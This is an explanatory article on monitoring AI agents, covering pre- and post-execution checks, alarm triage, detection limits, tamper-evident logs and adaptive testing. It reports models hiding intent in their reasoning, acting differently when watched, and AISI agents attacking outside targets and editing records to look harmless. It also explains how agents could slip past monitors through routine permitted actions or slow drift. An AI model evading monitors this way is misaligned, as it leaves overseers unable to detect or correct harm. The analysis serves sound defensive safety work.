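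Analysing records separately from the agent's work, as Google's service does, avoids slowing the agent down, but the harm may already have happened by the time the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That may be soon enough to undo a code change, but it is probably too late to stop a bank transfer.

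Google offers a separate check that can block a tool call before it runs. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a finance agent that is allowed to send unreleased results only to company addresses. A language model compares each proposed call with the company's rules and the user's request, so it allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. Google warns that the model's decisions may vary and advises customers to review them in a trial mode before letting the model block calls.

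Checks of this kind make the agent wait. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a language model that approves commands after reading a report of their effects in a sandbox. In one case, the report showed that a deployment tool would overwrite source code, a problem that auto mode had missed. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds and cost about 2 cents per task. At that speed, 40 approvals would add about two minutes to a run. The delay is reasonable for a bank transfer but hard to justify for every file an agent reads. A company could check payments and deletions in advance and analyse the rest afterwards.

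### Who reads the alarms?

The person who receives an alarm needs to know enough about the agent's task to judge the alarm. A security analyst may understand stolen credentials but not know whether an inventory agent should be downloading the whole catalogue. The warehouse manager would know, but might not recognise an attack. Judging an alarm therefore often requires input from both, especially if the response is to isolate the agent.

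The user is often the quickest person to ask about an alarm. OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause a long-running agent's session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This helps only if alarms are rare enough to get proper attention and the user is available, since an agent working overnight might wait hours for a reply.

Some engineers keep human review for their riskiest work. One at Gusto uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every tool call by hand when the agent works on live systems. Another at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built a similar system that automatically approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

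## Can an agent that adapts avoid being detected?

An agent can avoid detection if its bad runs leave almost the same record as its good ones. This is difficult to keep up over thousands of steps, and some kinds of harm always leave an unusual record. An adaptive agent changes its behaviour in response to monitoring, either through training or through its own reasoning. Nobody knows how well such agents could avoid detection in practice, because nearly all published tests used agents that didn't adapt.

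### Training, reasoning and slow change

Training can unintentionally teach an agent to get low anomaly scores. Suppose a company retrains its agent on past runs after removing those the monitor flagged. The original runs include two kinds of misconduct, with 50 runs of each, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second. Removing the flagged runs leaves 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second. If the new agent repeats the misconduct in its training data at the same rate, there will be half as much misconduct as before, but the monitor will catch only 18 per cent of it instead of 50 per cent. Correct alarms will fall from 50 to 9, so the company may believe it has solved most of the problem.

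Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. A developer who wants to discourage suspicious behaviour might use

reward = task score − λ × anomaly score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. An agent can raise this reward by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways that score low, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Leaving out the penalty may not be enough. If the monitor blocks actions during training, an agent whose misconduct goes unnoticed may complete more tasks and earn more reward.

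The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), in which GPT-4o was very effective at finding cheating by reading another model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The paper also found that models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intent in that reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from this that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

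Developers have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes training runs at OpenAI in which the models that awarded rewards could read the reasoning of the model being trained. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitoring but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and Redwood mostly agrees with its analysis. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8 per cent of the training episodes for three of its models. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that later models could partly inherit misleading reasoning if developers train them on it. These cases involve reasoning rather than actions, but training on an action monitor's scores would create the same incentive.

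An agent may also reason that someone is watching and behave accordingly. AISI has found that models sometimes do this, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Monitors are partly meant to deter bad behaviour, but if an agent behaves well because it expects to be caught otherwise, its behaviour in monitored tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Xu (2026) points out in *The Oversight Gap* that no single run can reveal this kind of adaptation, because it is a difference between runs. Researchers have to compare runs in which the agent believes someone is watching with runs in which it doesn't. They also need many runs, because agents act partly at random. If an agent breaks a rule in 2 per cent of runs when it believes someone is watching and in 5 per cent otherwise, researchers need about 600 runs of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of finding a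 statistically significant difference.

A monitor can miss slow change even if the agent never tries to hide anything. Suppose the invoice agent skips a required check in 1 per cent of payments, and small updates raise this by half a percentage point a month. After two years it skips the check in 13 per cent. If engineers refit the baseline every month, the monitor never compares two periods that differ by more than half a point. Dang advises engineers to build the baseline in a closed test environment, from tasks they have chosen themselves, to keep a patient attacker from contaminating it. Such tasks are probably less varied than real work, so the baseline may cause more false alarms.

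Keeping the original baseline as well as the updated one would reveal the 12-point rise, but an old baseline also flags harmless changes. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, such as playing arcade games and managing a web service. They then changed the conditions in which the programs ran. In three of the five, a monitor based on fixed records of normal runs missed at most 18 per cent of the failures that followed, but it also raised an alarm in 52 to 69 per cent of the cases where the program still worked.

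### The limit for any detector

A monitor's recall, R, can exceed its false-positive rate, F, only as far as the records of good and bad runs differ. The measure of that difference is the total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that the two groups give to any one event, such as an alarm:

R − F ≤ TV

Cao and colleagues note that the record here means everything the monitor receives, including any reference records.

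A monitor would reach the limit by flagging every record that is more probable in bad runs than in good ones, but a company never knows both probabilities exactly. Xu therefore distinguishes between information the record lacks and information in the record that the monitor fails to use. Suppose TV is 0.8, the best monitor the company could build with its present knowledge has an R − F of 0.6, and its actual monitor has 0.4. The company could raise R − F by 0.2 by using its present knowledge better, and by another 0.2 by learning more about misconduct. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 would require a more informative record.

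Real monitors can fall far short of the limit. Xu tested nine language models as monitors of an assistant that sometimes gave one customer another customer's data. In the easiest condition, TV was 1 because the leaked value had the wrong type, such as a blood group where a delivery address should be. A 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm, but the language models had an average R − F of only 0.22. In a related test, telling them to check the value's type raised it from 0.18 to 0.68. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may do better.

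An agent that adapts to one monitor needs to remove only the differences between its good and bad runs that this monitor uses. Another monitor reading the same record may still catch it. Avoiding every possible monitor of that record is much harder, because the agent would have to remove nearly all the differences.

### Short runs and long observation

Pinsker's inequality relates the limit to the size of the difference at each step. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step, which is the average extra surprise when a monitor uses the probabilities of good behaviour to predict bad behaviour. For n independent steps,

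TV ≤ √(n × d / 2)

If d is 0.0002 nats (a nat is the unit of surprise for natural logarithms), TV over 100 steps is at most √0.01, or 0.1. Recall can then be at most 11 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At a base rate of 1 in 100, about nine in ten alarms would be false even for a monitor that reached this limit. Over 10,000 steps the bound rises to 1, which no longer restricts the detector because TV can't exceed 1.

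The detector may still miss some bad agents after 10,000 steps. Suppose a good agent uses a certain search tool in 50 per cent of its steps, a bad one uses it in 51 per cent, and nothing else differs. The divergence is almost exactly 0.0002 nats per step. The best possible monitor counts how often the agent uses the tool. The table compares its recall with Pinsker's limit, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

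| Steps observed | Highest recall allowed by the bound | Recall from counting |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 11% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 37% |
| 40,000 | 100% | 95% |

Counting works better over time because the expected difference grows faster than the random variation. After 100 steps, the bad agent is expected to have used the tool one more time than the good one, but the count typically varies by about 5 either way. After 10,000 steps, the expected difference is 100 and the typical variation is 50. The number of steps needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in probability, so a bad agent that used the tool in 50.5 per cent of its steps would take four times as many steps to detect.

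This example makes several assumptions that favour the monitor. One is that the monitor can link all the steps to the same agent. If each run lasts 20 steps, 10,000 steps are spread over 500 runs, and a monitor that evaluates each run separately can't combine the evidence. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes *Meerkat*, a system that searches many runs together for this reason.

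Watching an agent for longer also helps only if the difference in its behaviour continues. If the agent misbehaves once and then acts normally, the later steps add no evidence. Even when misconduct continues, the harm may come before the monitor has enough evidence to detect it. For example, a monitor that needs 10,000 steps can't stop a fraudulent payment at step 30.

Steps in real runs also depend on each other. If the agent's choices came in blocks of ten identical steps, 10,000 steps would contain only as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones, and recall would fall from 37 per cent to 5 per cent.

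The example also assumes that engineers know the normal rate exactly and that it stays the same. If they had to estimate it from another 10,000 steps, recall would fall from 37 to about 18 per cent. If an update made a good agent use the tool in 51 per cent of its steps, the change would look exactly like misconduct.

Finally, the monitor has to track the right sign. If engineers know which tool matters, it needs about 33,000 steps to reach 90 per cent recall. If they track 1,000 possible signs instead, it needs about 77,000 steps for the same recall and overall false-positive rate. Not knowing which sign matters therefore requires only about 2.3 times as many steps, provided that the right one is among the 1,000.

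### Does imitating normal behaviour make an agent harmless?

One reply to all this is that an agent has to behave normally to avoid detection, and an agent that behaves normally does no harm. The limit on detectors gives some support to this argument. For any event A in the record,

P(A | adaptive agent) ≤ P(A | good agent) + TV

where TV is now the distance between all the runs of the two agents. Suppose a good invoice agent never sends the supplier register outside the company. If TV is 0.01, the adaptive agent can do so in at most 1 per cent of its runs. Each time it does, a monitor that flags this transfer can catch it without causing false alarms. Where harm requires an abnormal act that appears in the record, an agent that imitates a good one perfectly can't do that harm.

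The argument fails where the harmful act is also routine. A good invoice agent makes payments every day, so the inequality hardly restricts how often an adaptive agent can make them. If the record shows that the agent made an approved payment but not whose account received it, a payment to a fraudster looks the same as a payment to a supplier. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions security controls check, notes several reported attacks in which the agent did harm while staying within its authority.

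Detectors of AI-written text have a similar problem. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), all of them get worse as AI text becomes more like human text, because the total variation distance between the two shrinks. But a student who submits an AI-written essay as their own has cheated, however human the text looks.

A company can sometimes make a harmful act that looks routine stand out by recording more information about it. For example, it can keep a list of bank accounts that suppliers have confirmed by telephone, and record whether each payment went to one of them. A payment to the fraudster would then look abnormal. This takes extra work for every new supplier, and a false entry in the list would defeat it.

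Intrusion detection researchers have long known that a detector of unusual behaviour can miss an intruder who acts like an ordinary user. Dang reports that the behavioural firewall's main remaining weakness is harm done entirely through actions it permits. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports AISI's finding that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

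### Defences and their costs

Developers can prevent much of the accidental adaptation by not using alarms or anomaly scores to set rewards or select training runs. Choosing between versions of an agent by counting their alarms creates the same pressure to avoid detection, but more slowly. Keeping monitors out of training does remove an easy way to discourage misconduct that developers already know how to detect.

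A compromise is to filter the training runs with one monitor and keep a second only for measurement. In the retraining example, a second monitor that caught both kinds of misconduct equally well would show that misconduct had fallen by half, even though the first monitor's correct alarms fell by 82 per cent. This stops working if developers use the second monitor's results to decide what to train on.

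Using several monitors helps if they miss different things. In Cao and colleagues' study, agents wrote checks for their own programs, and in four of the five kinds of task those checks missed between 52 and 89 per cent of failures. A monitor built separately did much better in three of the four. The agents' checks missed failures because they didn't examine the data that would have revealed them, not because the agents were hiding anything. In one game, adding 32 randomly chosen statistical checks cut the share of missed failures from about half to 4 per cent. Telling the agent Codex that its checks were the only alarm cut missed failures in new programs for that game from 69 to 6 per cent, but three open models told the same thing about another task still missed at least 84 per cent.

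Different monitors don't always make different mistakes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a study in which combining three different monitors gave 2.4 times the improvement of combining three copies of one. But *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that weak monitors varied the most, while competent ones tended to agree. Changing a monitor's prompt changed detection by a factor of more than three, while adding a model from a different family brought no gain. A company should therefore improve its best monitor before adding others, especially since each new monitor can add false alarms.

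Restricting what an agent can do can prevent harm without detecting anything. If the payment tool rejects every payment that lacks a manager's approval, an unapproved payment fails however normal the rest of the run looks. But restrictions make agents less useful and require more maintenance. Dang's firewall made some legitimate tasks fail, and many more failed after the agent's tools changed. Fixed rules also can't stop a harmful payment that a manager has approved.

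AISI's agents attacked outside targets in July 2026. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring. It was not ready to resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October.

All these methods depend on an accurate record. In the worst of AISI's July runs, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, so a monitor that read only the edited version could have missed what happened. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical study of the limits of oversight, recommends adding a source of information that the agent doesn't control. A gateway between the agent and its tools can keep such a record if the agent has no permission to change it.

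Dang's firewall also makes tampering with its log detectable. Each log entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. An attacker who controls the whole computer could recalculate all the hashes, so the design allows the firewall to send the latest one to an outside service at regular intervals. Entries written since the last transfer remain at risk, and the public version of the software lacks this feature. The log covers only the calls that the firewall blocked, so it would be of little use for investigating harm from calls that the firewall allowed. A full log would help more, but it would take up more storage and reduce privacy.

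### Testing against opponents that adapt

The most direct way to find out whether a monitor resists adaptation is to test it against an opponent that knows about the monitor and can change its approach. These tests take a lot of work because engineers have to repeat them whenever the agent or monitor changes. Passing shows only that the monitor withstood that particular opponent, given the time and information the opponent had.

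Researchers have seldom tested whether monitors can detect an agent that adapts to avoid them. They tested PrefixGuard, TrajAD and SafetyDrift on stored runs, which can't change in response to a monitor. *guardscope* found only one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces a written policy. The monitor withstood the attacks, but the researchers had tried only one attack template. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) found that only seven of the 22 studies it reviewed had tested a defence, and it lists the lack of adaptive testing among the field's weaknesses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether monitors of agents' actions can withstand a strong adaptive attack.

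Detectors would probably do worse in tests against agents that adapt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that defences typically do worse when attackers can try them out first, and that most studies of defences omit the false-positive rate. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) points out that in machine learning generally, researchers often defeat a new defence soon after its release because its designers hadn't tested it against adaptive attacks.

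Dang ran a small adaptive test in which a simulated attacker could learn from 100 of the firewall's decisions about each target, and 1.2 per cent of its attacks succeeded. In a separate test, 18 per cent of deliberately altered inputs got past the firewall's check on text, so the 1.2 per cent figure doesn't apply to every kind of adaptation. Using a list of exact permitted values cut the 18 per cent to 0.4 per cent, assuming that every argument that needed protection had been listed.

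Most of these tests involve an outside attacker who adapts, and very few involve an agent that does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* explains that the difference matters because the adversary in its experiments could only reword the text around actions the agent had already taken, whereas an agent working against its monitor chooses the actions.
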